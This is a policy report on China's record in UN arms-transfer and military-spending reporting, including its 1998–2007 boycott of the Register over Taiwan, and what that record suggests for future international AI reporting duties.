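# China's record in multilateral military transparency mechanisms and what it predicts for AI reporting

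## What the mechanisms ask states to disclose

Military transparency mechanisms are standing arrangements under which governments give each other, or the United Nations, information about their weapons, forces and defence budgets. China has taken part in several since the early 1990s, steadily in some and on and off in others. Governments have now begun to discuss similar arrangements for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI reporting duty would have a state tell other states, or an international body, about its AI systems, computing power, incidents or military uses. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found growing support among states for measures of this general kind, but no advanced multilateral discussion of what they should contain. Anyone trying to predict how China would behave under such a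 duty will look first at its record in the existing mechanisms.

### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as exchanging information, meant to reduce the risk that states misread each other's military activity. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines it more broadly as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities", avert escalation, lower tension and build trust. The term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which, as Puscas recounts, 35 states agreed on voluntary information exchange, notification and observation for major military activities. The Vienna Document of 1990 added yearly exchanges of military information and on-site inspections. UNODA's *Military confidence building measures* now lists measures ranging from hotlines and advance notice of exercises to the exchange of data on arms transfers, budgets and defence policy.

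The usual reason given for volunteering such facts is reassurance. A neighbour that can see a force growing, but not how fast or to what end, may assume the worst and arm in response, and published figures can correct an exaggerated estimate. UNODA adds that disclosed data can give early warning of a build-up and leave time for diplomacy. Disclosure can also have domestic benefits. Chalmers and Greene (1999), in *The UN Register of Conventional Arms*, observed that several major exporters did not compile figures on their own yearly arms exports until the UN asked for them, and that legislatures and citizens used the published data to hold their armed forces to account. But a government that thinks its rivals overestimate its strength, or that values their uncertainty, has a reason to withhold the figures.

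### The UN Register

The General Assembly set up the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991. Each year the UN asks every member state to report, by 31 May, the major weapons it exported and imported during the previous calendar year. One state's submission for one year is a return. An information booklet by the United Nations (2001) defined the seven categories of weapon as follows:

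1. Battle tanks: armoured fighting vehicles of at least 16.5 tonnes with a main gun of at least 75 mm.
2. Armoured combat vehicles: those that carry a squad of four or more infantrymen, or mount a missile launcher or a weapon of at least 12.5 mm.
3. Large-calibre artillery: guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm and above.
4. Combat aircraft.
5. Attack helicopters.
6. Warships: vessels of 750 tonnes or more, and smaller ones that carry missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 km.
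7. Missiles and missile launchers with a range of at least 25 km, but not ground-to-air missiles.

Expert reviews have since amended some of the wording, and categories four and five now include armed drones. The thresholds matter because they determine which weapons go unreported. Under the 2001 definitions, for example, a state that imported a battery of long-range air-defence missiles did not have to report the missiles.

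For each category, the state reports how many items it transferred and the country they came from or went to. It counts deliveries, not orders, and each government applies its own test of when a transfer takes effect. States may also give the type and model in a "remarks" column, so returns that follow the rules can differ greatly in detail. Chalmers and Greene report that in the returns for 1997, the United States listed its missile exports to South Korea model by model (40 AIM-7s, 190 AIM-120s and so on), while Britain wrote that it had sent the United Arab Emirates 338 missiles and launchers, without stating the type.

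A state with no transfers to report can send a nil return. Of the 93 returns that had arrived by mid-August 2007, 52 were nil, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. Under the current rules, which UNODA (2026) sent to all member states in February, a government that plans no transfers can also file a rolling nil return valid for three years.

Since 2003 states have also been able to report transfers of small arms, including rifles, machine guns, light mortars and similar weapons, though the request is weaker than for the original categories. Wezeman and Wezeman point out in *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures* that this was mostly meant to curb illicit trade, not to reassure neighbours. The General Assembly now uses the term "Seven-Plus-One" formula. In December 2025 it stressed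 the importance of reporting small arms, but still only for states "in a position to do so".

The same phrase applies to weapons a state already holds and those it buys from its own factories, where its effects have been more serious. When the General Assembly created the Register, the understanding was that it would soon treat holdings and domestic procurement the same way as trade. The 1994 and 1997 reviews ended without agreement on this; China, India and Israel were among the states that were not ready. States are still only weakly invited to report this information, and few do. Wezeman and Wezeman counted 70 returns for 2022, of which 12 covered holdings and 4 covered domestic procurement. Outsiders therefore learn far more from the Register about a country that buys its weapons abroad than about one that makes them, since a large producer can file a faultless return every year and disclose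 almost nothing about how it equips its own forces.

No inspector checks the returns, but if both exporter and importer file, anyone can compare their figures as a rough cross-check. When South Africa reported selling two Impala aircraft to Cameroon and Cameroon reported six, South Africa rechecked, found its own mistake and corrected it. But Chalmers and Greene put the overall matching rate at only about 40 per cent, and at 24 per cent for American exports. They blamed clerical errors, shipping times and differing definitions far more than deceit. Holdings and domestic procurement have no cross-check because they involve no trading partner.

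States also face no penalty for staying out. Saudi Arabia, one of the largest arms importers, has never filed a report. More than 110 states a year took part in the early 2000s, but the number fell to 41 in 2021 before recovering to 75 by 2025.

### The UN spending report

The General Assembly agreed on the older mechanism, the United Nations Report on Military Expenditures, in 1980. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), it was called the Standardized Instrument until 2012. Its first purpose was to prepare for cuts in military budgets. Kelly's *The reporting of military expenditure data, 2001–10* describes how that aim gave way to the more modest one of building trust. By 30 April, states should report what they actually spent on their armed forces in the latest fiscal year, in their own currency, though many send planned figures because their accounts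 have not yet closed.

A state chooses among four forms. The standardized form is a large matrix that sets types of cost against branches of the forces. The UN added a simplified form in 2002, because it believed that the matrix was putting countries off. There is also a form for a single total, and a nil form for states without armed forces. How much the choice matters is easiest to see with an invented country that spent 100 billion dinars last year:

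| Form | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| Standardized | The total, and each type of cost for each branch. The navy's 9 billion for procurement appears in subcategories, and strategic forces and military aid to other states have their own columns. |
| Simplified | 40 billion went on personnel, 30 on operations and maintenance, 22 on procurement and construction, 8 on research and development. If the state also fills in the columns for the services, the navy's 9 billion for procurement and construction is visible, but not what it bought. |
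| Single figure | 100 billion. |
| Nil | Nothing. A country with an army could not honestly use this form. |

States rarely report at the level of detail in the top row. Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Guide to State Participation in the UN Report on Military Expenditures*, found that no state used the standardized form in full detail in 2020 or 2021. The current rules let each government choose its form, including another organisation's format (UNODA 2026). China used the simplified form in 2010, as did eleven other countries in Kelly's count.

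Even a detailed return depends on judgements about what counts as military spending, so two honest officials could arrive at different totals for the same country. A social ministry may pay for military pensions, and the interior ministry may pay for armed police. Each government also decides which paramilitary forces could fight a war. States can explain their choices in notes, but they do not always do so.

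Sixty-six states filed in 2025, up from 58 the year before. According to Wezeman and Wezeman, four of the five largest military spenders in 2022 sent no return for that year: the United States (none since its return for 2015), China (none since 2021), Russia (none since 2020) and Saudi Arabia (none ever). Not every absence reflects secrecy, since 152 of the 168 states whose spending SIPRI estimated for 2021 had published their military budgets in official sources at home.

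### White papers and the P5 process

A defence white paper is a public government document on defence policy, forces and spending. The State Council Information Office issues China's. White papers follow no common form, so each government decides what to include and how to argue its case. For example, the *Arms Control and Disarmament* chapter of China's 1998 white paper discusses the large nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia.

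The P5 are the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The P5 process is their series of meetings on nuclear policy and disarmament. Its most tangible product is the P5 glossary, an agreed multilingual list of nuclear terms. The glossary discloses no weapons or budgets, but diplomats consider shared vocabulary a confidence-building measure in itself. Puscas, for example, cites a 2013 decision in which European and North American states set a long-term goal of producing a common glossary for cyber security.

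### Filing, completeness and duty

This report distinguishes filing, which is whether a state sends a return at all, from completeness, which is how much of the requested information the return contains and how well it matches outside data. Official tallies record only filing. In the Secretary-General's 2006 report on the Register, a "yes" in the table meant that a state had submitted data on imports or exports, even if the data omitted a good deal. The United States, for example, filed an incomplete return for 2022. It listed 44 combat aircraft delivered to seven countries, but Wezeman and Wezeman found at least 17 more in other public records, 12 of them for Qatar. A government can also publish a detailed budget at home and send the UN nothing.

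The other distinction is between voluntary and binding reporting. A state can leave the UN Register or the UN spending report without breaking a promise. A binding duty usually comes from a treaty the state has ratified, and failure to report is a violation that other parties can raise. China has accepted binding duties. NTI's *China Chemical Overview* records that China declared a small past programme of offensive chemical weapons when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. In December 2000, while it was staying out of the Register, China still submitted its ten-page *National annual report submitted in accordance with article 13, para. 4* (2000), which an international protocol on mines and booby-traps requires.

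The Vienna Document offers a partial test of whether binding duties produce more reporting. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, but it requires the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) to exchange data on their forces and major weapons every year. In 2023, 51 of them (89 per cent) did so, while 36 per cent of UN members reported to the Register. This comparison overstates the effect of the requirement, because European governments are also the most willing voluntary reporters and supplied 37 of that year's 70 Register returns. The OSCE data also stay confidential among the participants, which may make states more willing to be candid. Some states still do not comply, and Wezeman and Wezeman list Russia's failure to report to the OSCE among the most notable gaps of 2023.

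### China's main steps

Published accounts disagree about when China left the Register. China Economic Review's *China to increase military transparency* reports that it had provided no data "since 1996". The Arms Control Association wrote in 2007 that China had not taken part since 1997, and in another article that it stopped in 1998. The confusion comes from the lag between the year a return covers and the year a state files it. China filed in each of the Register's first five years, from 1993 to 1997, with returns covering 1992 to 1996. It did not file the return for 1997, which was due in 1998. Its last data before the break are therefore for 1996, although it stopped filing in 1998. A news report by Deen (1998), in *United Nations*, dates the formal withdrawal to early November 1998.

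*UN Register of Conventional Arms* (2011), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also mentions 1996, but as the year the United States began reporting arms sales to Taiwan, the practice China was protesting. In September 2007 the ministry announced that China would resume submitting returns to the Register and begin reporting its military spending to the UN.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1993 | China files its first Register return, covering 1992. |
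| 1997 | It files its fifth, covering 1996, the last before the break. It ratifies the Chemical Weapons Convention and declares a past programme. |
| 1998 | It files no Register return and in November announces its withdrawal. It publishes a defence white paper with a chapter on arms control. |
| 2000 | Still outside the Register, it submits a treaty-required report on mines. |
| 2007 | It returns to the Register and announces that it will report military spending. |
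| 2010 | It sends a spending return on the simplified form. |
| 2015 | The P5 publish the first edition of their glossary. |
| 2022 | The P5 publish the second edition. |
| 2023 | China sends no spending return for 2022. |

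## Why China left the UN arms register and came back

China stopped filing with the UN Register after the United States began listing its arms deliveries to Taiwan, and resumed after a nine-year absence, once the United States had stopped listing them. This resembles a natural experiment, because one condition changed and then changed back while much else stayed the same. If the listing caused the absence, China objected to the listing rather than to disclosing what the Register asked of it. If the listing was an excuse, the absence suggests a wider reluctance to disclose, and forecasters should expect other excuses in other mechanisms.

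### From protest to withdrawal

China filed a return for every year from 1992 to 1996, giving the number of weapons it had traded in each category but not their types. Chalmers and Greene recall that in the Register's early years China regularly complained that the requirements were close to too burdensome and might even threaten its national security.

In its return for 1996, the United States listed its deliveries to Taiwan for the first time. Beijing considers Taiwan a province of China. Taiwan has no seat at the UN, and the UN did not ask it for returns. Washington put the deliveries in a footnote, which marked them as a special case, but China still protested in 1997 that American transfers to Taiwan were "neither legitimate nor transfers between sovereign States". It asked the UN to delete such entries from future reports.

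The United States repeated the footnote in its next return. It reported that during 1997 it had delivered 30 M-60 battle tanks, 60 F-16 combat aircraft, nine AH-1 attack helicopters and 248 AIM-7 missiles to Taiwan. By SIPRI's estimate, Taiwan imported more major weapons that year than any other buyer. The UN Secretariat printed the American return unaltered, with a disclaimer that the wording implied no opinion about the legal status of any territory.

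China's return for 1997 was due on 31 May 1998, but China never submitted it. The UN report with the second footnote is dated 2 September, so China had already missed the deadline when the American figures became public. It may have been holding back its return to see whether the United States would heed the protest. In early November, China's representative Li Changhe made the break explicit in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Li argued that the Register should record only transfers between sovereign states, and that listing Taiwan violated China's sovereignty and interfered in its internal affairs. Deen reported at the time that China had vowed to stay out unless the United States dropped Taiwan from its list.

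China continued to take part in discussions about the Register's rules after it stopped submitting data. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in 2011 that China had taken part in every group of experts that reviewed the Register, which would include the reviews in 2000 and 2003, when China was not submitting data.

### The settlement of 2006

The next review gave the two governments a solution. The United Nations invited twenty states to take part, with Roberto García Moritán, Argentina's vice-minister of foreign affairs, as chair (*Fifth Expert Review of Register of Conventional Arms at Headquarters*). The group recommended by consensus that the Register apply only to UN members. In the 1990s, the UN had also invited returns from observers such as Switzerland. According to Reaching Critical Will (2006), the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom,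 the members-only rule excluded Taiwan and Palestine, so China would contribute again.

A rule about membership let everyone avoid the question of Taiwan's status. In December, the UN General Assembly adopted the experts' recommendations in a resolution, *Transparency in armaments* (2006), that does not mention Taiwan.

The same experts approved a standard form for reporting small arms transfers, which quickly led more governments to report them. The number rose from about half a dozen for 2005 to 27 for 2006, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Trade Dips But Still Brisk in 2006*.

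The experts' rule on Taiwan still depended on American cooperation, because each exporter fills in its own form. The United States agreed in the summer of 2006 to leave its deliveries to Taiwan out of future filings, as the Arms Control Association also reported. On 23 August China told the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, that it would file again once a "certain country" stopped registering its arms trade with Taiwan.

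China then waited for the first return in which the United States could keep its promise. That return covered 2006, was due on 31 May 2007, and listed 29 customers but not Taiwan. In September, *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Jiang Yu's Remarks on China's Participation* (2007) announced that China would resume filing because the country concerned had stopped listing Taiwan. China sent the UN its arms data for 2006 before the end of 2007.

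| Returns covering | Does the United States list deliveries to Taiwan? | Does China file? |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1995 | No | Yes |
| 1996 | Yes, for the first time | Yes, and it protests |
| 1997–2005 | Yes | No |
| 2006–2009 | No | Yes |

### Was Taiwan the real reason?

In March 1999, a few months after the withdrawal, Chalmers and Greene argued that China had left because of Taiwan's status, not because it was unhappy with the amount of information the Register required. They cited China's five unbroken years of filing, its 1997 protest and its own explanation for leaving. They took some comfort from the quarrel, since a dispute about symbols suggested that governments had accepted the Register's main requirements. Their explanation implied that China would come back if Taiwan was no longer listed, and China did come back eight years later.

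Still, China had complained about the burden before it complained about Taiwan, and when it left, a government uneasy about disclosure could see that pressure for more detail was rising. France began to state the types of weapon it exported in 1996, Britain in 1997 and the United States in 1998. By then Russia was the only exporter still in the Register that withheld this information. The 1997 expert review had also recommended that the UN publish what states volunteered about their holdings and domestic procurement, which until then had mostly been kept in a filing cabinet at UN headquarters.

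China did not have to leave the register to avoid disclosing more. Russia withheld the types of its exports and India those of its imports, and both kept filing. China had also already helped block a firmer request for data on military holdings and domestic procurement. So in 1998 it could have filed the same sparse report as in earlier years. It did so when it came back. *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022) found that China and Russia still gave only the number of items in each category, as they had for thirty years.

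China's general attitude to disclosure did not change much either. In the August 2006 Geneva debate where it promised to return to the register, China joined Russia and India in expressing reservations about total transparency. Reaching Critical Will noted that it also opposed uniform standards, arguing that each country should decide on its own measures in light of its situation. China was wary of disclosure both when it was filing in the early 1990s and when it was about to resume, so this attitude alone cannot explain why it stopped filing and then restarted.

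In 1997 France delivered an estimated 24 Mirage 2000-5 fighters, with their missiles, and three frigates to Taiwan. These deliveries made up 62 per cent of all French arms exports that year, but France left them out of its return to the Register. The United States was the only exporter that listed Taiwan. Both countries were arming Taiwan on a large scale, but China's complaint about the Register concerned only the United States. China objected to seeing Taiwan on an official UN list of arms recipients, where it might look like a state.

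That position is odd for a country that took the Register's purpose seriously. China had as much reason as any government to want an official count of the weapons reaching Taiwan, but it gave priority to the symbolic issue.

The suspicion that Taiwan was only a pretext is harder to test. France's silence does not help, because a government looking for a pretext would also have used the American footnote. China's later conduct is better evidence against it. China named a single condition in 1998, repeated it in 2006, accepted in 2007 that the United States had met it, and added no new demands. It announced its return to the register about three months after the deadline for the first American report without Taiwan.

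China's absence also hid fairly little. Exporters continued to report what they sold to China. For 2006 alone, Russia reported sending it 944 missiles and missile systems and two warships, and Ukraine reported sending 590 missiles and missile systems. For 1997, Pakistan reported receiving eight missiles or launchers from China. Chinese sales to countries that sent no returns did disappear from the register. SIPRI put all of China's exports of major weapons in 1997 at 170 million dollars, or about 0.7 per cent of the world total. Hiding the unreported sales is a possible but weak motive for a nine-year boycott.

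China's return is less clear evidence of the listing's effect than its departure. China announced the return together with the decision to report military spending, which had nothing to do with Taiwan, and in 2007 it seems to have been growing more open about its military in general. Ending the listing may therefore have been necessary for China's return but not sufficient. If Washington had given way in 1999, as Chalmers and Greene wanted, China might have come back at once or found reasons to wait.

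The evidence better fits a milder version of the suspicion, that China left because of Taiwan but found it easy to leave because it did not value the Register much. It had filed a return and protested in the same year, 1997, and could have kept doing both indefinitely. Instead it stopped participating for nine years over a footnote. It seems to have suffered no serious consequences, and the experts eventually adopted a rule that suited it.

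Other governments have also tied their reporting to unrelated disputes. Most Arab states boycott the Register because it leaves out nuclear weapons, including Israel's undeclared arsenal. Egypt has filed only once, for 1992. Israel files regularly, but it said in 2007 that it would not add data on its holdings until more of its neighbours took part. The Arab boycott has outlasted China's, probably because the Arab states' demand is much harder to meet than China's, which the United States could satisfy by deleting a few lines from a form.

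### What the compromise cost

The settlement closely resembled the advice Chalmers and Greene gave in 1999. They wanted the United States, France and other suppliers to report their deliveries to Taiwan to their own legislatures, and also suggested reporting them through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that exchange information on arms sales. But if suppliers had to choose between listing Taiwan in the Register and having China in it, Chalmers and Greene thought they should choose China. They gave this advice reluctantly, because a war could start in the Taiwan Strait and leaving out weapons delivered to Taiwan goes against the Register's main purpose.

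The figures for 1997 show the loss. Taiwan received about 84 modern fighters that year, and the Register listed 60 of them, all American. Under the present rule it would list none. Taiwan cannot fill the gap by reporting its imports, because it cannot file a return. The American totals for 2006 and 2007, 934 and 1,403 weapons, both leave out any weapons that went to Taiwan. Congress still receives notices of proposed sales, which contain much of the missing information, but they do not show what was delivered, and some deals take years to carry out.

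In exchange, the Register got China's figures. China reported exporting 387 weapons in 2006 and 120 in 2007, according to Boese's *Global Arms Exports Soar in 2007*. Five of the nine buyers in 2007 were African: Chad, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania. Wezeman and Wezeman found that China's report for 2021 included numbers of armoured vehicles sent to African states that no other open source had given, although Chinese entries do not always match those of the buyers.

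Measured by the volume of trade in 1997, the Register lost more coverage than it regained. It lost Taiwan, then the world's largest arms importer, and regained China, which had less than one per cent of the export market. The comparison is a little unfair, because deliveries to Taiwan were heavy that year. China has also since become one of the ten largest exporters, so its absence today would leave a much bigger gap.

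The political argument for the bargain was that a long Chinese boycott could ruin the Register. Chalmers and Greene feared that it would damage the Register's legitimacy and encourage other reluctant governments to leave. This mostly did not happen. Participation rose while China was absent, reaching 124 returns for 2001. The one suspicious case is Iran, which had filed in each of the first five years, always with figures that exactly matched those of its suppliers, notably China. It had not filed by March 1999, and by 2007 it had sent nothing since 1999, though it may have had its own reasons.

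The Register's coverage also held up. Reaching Critical Will put it at 97 per cent of the conventional arms trade in 2006, when China was still not participating, and UNODA now estimates about 90 per cent of the volume. The two estimates may rest on different methods, so the drop between them is weak evidence of a decline. Both suggest that the Register was in less danger without China than its supporters had thought.

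China's ministry linked its return to the United States having stopped listing Taiwan, and it never promised to stay unconditionally. If Washington resumed its footnote on Taiwan, China would very likely stop filing again. It would probably react the same way to an AI reporting duty that required governments to name Taiwan as a trading partner.

### Filing since 2007

China's foreign ministry stated in April 2011 that the country had submitted data every year since 2007, which would cover the returns for 2006 to 2009. Boese's figures confirm the returns for 2006 and 2007. Wezeman and Wezeman describe most large exporters as regular participants over the following decade, so China probably filed every year, though this is not certain. They record that China filed for 2021 and that Russia was the only one of the ten largest exporters that did not file for 2022.

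The Stimson Center (2025), an American research institute, lists a Chinese report to the UN Register for 2024 that covers exports of major weapons. China made this report public but restricted access to its Arms Trade Treaty report for the same year. The treaty requires members to report their arms transfers. For 2023, there is a general assurance from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, given in October 2025, that China "participates actively" in work on the Register.

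| Return covering | China | Russia and the United States | States filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Filed, after nine years out | Both filed | 93 by mid-August 2007 |
| 2007 | Filed | Both filed | 85 by late September 2008 |
| 2008–2009 | Filed, by its own account | Russia filed | |
| 2010–2019 | Probably filed in most or all years | Russia missed 2011 | |
| 2020 | Probably filed | Russia filed; the United States was late | 41 |
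| 2021 | Filed | Russia filed; the United States was late | 56 |
| 2022 | Filed | Russia did not file; the United States did | 70 |
| 2023 | Probably filed | The United States completed the form | 71 |
| 2024 | Filed | Neither had filed by October 2025 | 75 |

The counts in the last column keep changing because late returns arrive for years. Wezeman and Wezeman counted 70 returns for 2022 by the end of 2023, and the Stimson Center counted 77 for the same year by October 2025. UNODA's disarmament yearbook gives a total of 65 returns received in 2024, while its *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) gives 71. Despite these differences, participation clearly fell, from well over half of the UN's members in the early 2000s to about a fifth in 2021.

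The fall in reporting makes China's record look more impressive than it is, because most of the lost returns were nil returns, in which countries declared that they had traded nothing. Holtom and colleagues report that nil returns made up an average of 59 per cent of all submissions in 2000–2003, and 10 per cent for 2020. At those rates, the 124 returns for 2001 included roughly 73 nil returns and 51 that reported transfers, while the 41 returns for 2020 included about 4 and 37. Nil returns therefore account for more than four-fifths of the decline, and the number of states reporting transfers fell by only about a quarter. The experts who reviewed the Register in 2022 attributed the decline to a lack of staff to compile the data and a view among many governments that the Register had little to do with their own concerns, such as terrorism and organised crime. Some governments also had several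 other reports to write.

The recovery since then also has a mundane explanation. Since 2022, members of the Arms Trade Treaty have been able to tick a box on their yearly treaty report and have it forwarded to the Register. Of the 50 states that published their treaty reports for 2024, 36 had authorised this. UNODA has also run training workshops and reminded governments to file. Ten more states in the Americas accounted for most of the increase in 2023.

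China should therefore be compared with other large exporters, for which filing is normal. All of the top twenty exporters for 1992–2021 have filed at least once, and half of them sent at least 27 of the 30 returns due in that period. China missed nine, so it sent at most 21, while Russia missed only one.

China's recent filing record compares well with the rest of the P5's. Russia sent its return for 2021 in mid-2022, after it had invaded Ukraine, but did not file for 2022. The United States filed late for 2020 and did not file for 2021 until 2023, a delay that a State Department official blamed on staffing problems. In February 2025 the American mission to the OSCE circulated a completed UN form for 2023, although returns for that year had been due at the UN the previous May. By 5 October 2025 the UN had received returns for 2024 from 68 states, including China and Britain but not Russia,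 the United States or France. France has been late before. In August 2007 the UN was still waiting for its return as well as China's. One or more of the three missing states may have filed for 2024 after 5 October, because seven more returns had arrived by the time UNODA announced its total of 75.

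## China's reports to the UN on military spending

When China ended its boycott of the Register in September 2007, it also committed to reporting its military spending to the UN every year. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised "basic data" for the latest fiscal year and called this a significant step towards transparency. In a speech the same year, the ministry offered to help make the UN spending report more universal and more effective. China has since missed several years. Unlike during its boycott of the Register, it did not protest or set a condition for resuming. Its officials have instead claimed in public that it files every year.

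### The first returns

China says it first reported its military spending to the UN in 2007, 27 years after the UN spending report was created. *The reporting of military expenditure data*, by Perdomo and Blomström, counts 66 countries that had sent figures by mid-October of that year. China was one of 18 that used only the simplified form. It also gave figures directly to SIPRI, which makes its own requests to governments, but did not use SIPRI's questionnaire.

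The foreign ministry announced the second return, covering 2007, in early September 2008. Its spokeswoman Jiang Yu said that it contained more information than the first and explained the main purposes of the spending, according to Xinhua's *China submits 2007 military expenditure report to UN* (2008). China Daily (2008), a state newspaper, described it as one of several steps towards openness, alongside military exchanges and a defence white paper every two years. *The reporting of military expenditure data*, by Perdomo and Kelly, records that China again used the simplified form, so the extra information must have been in that form or in attached notes. It lists no Chinese reply to SIPRI's own request that year.

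The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2024) reprints an example of the simplified form, the United States' return for fiscal 2023. The middle column lists what a government would have to report separately on the standardized form.

| Line | Detail on the standardized form | United States, fiscal 2023 (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
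| Personnel | Conscripts, active forces, reserves, civilian staff, pensions | 183.9 |
| Operations and maintenance | Materials for current use, repairs, purchased services | 317.6 |
| Procurement and construction | Aircraft, missiles, nuclear warheads, ships, armoured vehicles, artillery, ammunition; airbases, naval bases and other building | 141.7 |
| Research and development | Basic and applied research; development and testing | 122.0 |
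| Other | | Blank |
| Total | | 820.3 |

The four lines add up to 765.2 billion dollars, 55.1 billion less than the total. According to a note, the total also covers family housing, atomic energy defence activities and some military intelligence work. The United States left the columns for the separate services empty and took its figures from a published White House budget table.

Governments agreed on some changes to the form in 2011, so China's early returns may have looked slightly different. Neither version would show what China spent on missiles or nuclear warheads.

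China's choice of form was common. Of the 54 governments in the UN's 2024 report, 26 used the simplified form and 21 used the standardized one. Governments that use the standardized form differ in how much detail they give. For 2023, Australia entered all 12.6 billion Australian dollars of its procurement as "other", while Romania listed 2.0 billion lei for aircraft and 1.6 billion lei for missiles separately.

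### Which years are missing

Zhang Yesui, a spokesperson for China's national legislature, said in May 2020 that China had reported to the UN every year since 2007, according to Xinhua (2020), the state news agency. In March 2022 Wu Qian, a military spokesperson, said China had reported every year since 2008, according to China Daily. Both were answering the charge that China hides part of its military spending.

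Outside counts contradict these claims. Wezeman and Wezeman found that China filed no reports for 2018 or 2019 and resumed only in 2022, when it filed a late report for 2020. The report for 2018 had been due in April 2019, more than a year before Zhang spoke. There were probably earlier gaps too. Kelly's *The reporting of military expenditure data to the United Nations* lists 43 governments that had filed by September 2015, and Japan is the only one in East Asia.

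*What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a guide by the American research institute CSIS, lists short Chinese returns for fiscal years including 2006, 2007, 2008, 2017, 2020 and 2021. The list omits a return that Kelly counted in 2010, which presumably covered 2009, so it may also omit returns from the years that followed. Wezeman and Wezeman warn that none of the UN's public records is complete.

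| Fiscal year | Did China file? |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Yes, in 2007 |
| 2007 | Yes, by early September 2008 |
| 2008 | Yes |
| 2009 | Probably, in 2010 |
| 2010–2013 | Unclear |
| 2014 | Not by mid-September 2015 |
| 2015–2016 | Unclear |
| 2017 | Yes |
| 2018–2019 | No |
| 2020 | Yes, but not until 2022 |
| 2021 | Yes, probably in 2023 |
| 2022 | Not by the end of 2023 |
| 2023 | Not by July 2024 |
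| 2024 | Not by July 2025 |

The last report for which there is good evidence covers spending in 2021. Wezeman and Wezeman recorded at the end of 2023 that China had sent none "since 2021". They must have meant the year of the spending rather than the year of filing, because they had already recorded a Chinese filing in 2022. CSIS also lists a report for 2021. China had not sent that report by the end of 2022, so it probably did so in 2023.

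China is not among the 54 governments in the UN's July 2024 table or the 62 in the July 2025 edition. Its absence is not strong evidence that it failed to report, because it usually files late and would often be missing from a table drawn up in July. Its first return came more than four months after the April deadline, the second seems to have been about as late, and those for 2020 and 2021 were each at least eight months late.

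UNODA (2026) gives final totals of 58 returns for 2024 and 66 for 2025, so the July tables each missed only about four governments. China could be one of them. It could also have filed for 2025, since that return was not due until 30 April 2026. The printed tables end in July 2025, and UNODA now publishes returns through an online database.

China does not seem to have given a reason for the gaps. Zhang and Wu could hardly have offered one, since they claimed there were no gaps. The General Assembly encourages governments that do not file to tell the Secretary-General why, so China could explain the gaps without starting a public dispute.

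### The other large spenders

All five permanent members of the UN Security Council filed reports in 2007, the year China started. None of the later tables below includes all five.

| Returns received by | P5 states that had filed | P5 states that had not |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | All five | None |
| November 2008 | China, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | France |
| September 2015 | Russia, United States | China, France, United Kingdom |
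| December 2022 (for 2021) | France | China, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| July 2024 | France, United States | China, Russia, United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | France | China, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

Late returns would change some of these rows, including China's for 2021, but not the general pattern of irregular filing by the P5. The United States sent nothing for seven years after its return for 2015, filed on time in April 2024, and was missing again from the July 2025 table. Wezeman and Wezeman found no Russian return after the one for 2020, and Russia is in neither of the last two tables. Britain has been missing about as often as China, though its absence has attracted less comment.

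Most of the world's military spending goes unreported to the UN. Wezeman and Wezeman calculated that the 36 states that had filed for 2021 by the end of 2022 accounted for 20 per cent of the world total. Eight of the 15 largest spenders had not filed. India appears in neither the 2024 nor the 2025 table.

Most large arms exporters routinely file with the Register, so China's nine missing years there stood out. Not filing spending reports is common among the largest military spenders, but Japan and South Korea, the two neighbours with perhaps the most interest in China's figures, filed in both 2024 and 2025, as did Germany and Italy.

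### Why did China stop?

China's pattern of filing does not fit reciprocity with the United States. The United States stopped filing after its return for 2015, but China filed for 2017, 2020 and 2021. When the United States filed again in 2024, China was missing from that year's table and the next. China may still have noticed that the largest spender could stop filing for years without consequence.

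The general decline in participation explains more, although the timing is wrong for China, which reported fairly often when participation was lowest and stopped as it recovered. Participation fell from 81 states for 2001 to 43 in September 2015, and SIPRI's 2020 paper *Transparency in Arms Procurement* described it as very low. The UN's July 2021 report included returns from 40 governments. According to Wezeman and Wezeman, between 30 and 46 states reported for each year from 2017 to 2021, including late reports. China reported for three of those five years. For 2022, the number of states rose to 62, with particularly strong growth in Europe, the Americas, and Asia and Oceania, but China did not report.

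Some of the recovery in reporting comes from very short reports. The July 2025 table includes eight nil returns and seven reports that give only a single figure. Even without the nil returns, 54 governments reported something, compared with 39 in September 2015.

Two explanations remain, and they are harder to separate. China may have decided to disclose less, or it may not care much whether it files. Its continued returns to the Register, including those for 2021 and 2024, favour the first explanation. China clearly has officials who can complete a UN return on time, and a Register return like China's reveals very little about its own forces, while a spending return deals entirely with them. A government that wanted to appear cooperative while protecting information about its military would keep filing Register returns and stop reporting its spending.

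But China could file a report without revealing that information. Israel and Moldova each sent a single figure in both 2024 and 2025, using a form that does not ask for a breakdown. China already announces a total for its defence budget every year, though whether that total is complete is disputed. SIPRI's estimate of Chinese spending in 2021 drew partly on budget papers from the finance ministry's website, including one on the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. Sending the UN the published total would disclose nothing new.

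Filling in the form is not much of an obstacle either. In 2011 a UN group of experts blamed low participation partly on the form's complexity and partly on a lack of capacity, political commitment or interest. SIPRI's *Compendium of examples to A Practical Guide to State Participation* (2022) contains sample UN forms that SIPRI researchers filled in for other countries from public budgets, so the Chinese finance ministry can fill one in for China. Kelly argued more generally that a government that has filed at least once probably has the capacity to report but lacks the commitment.

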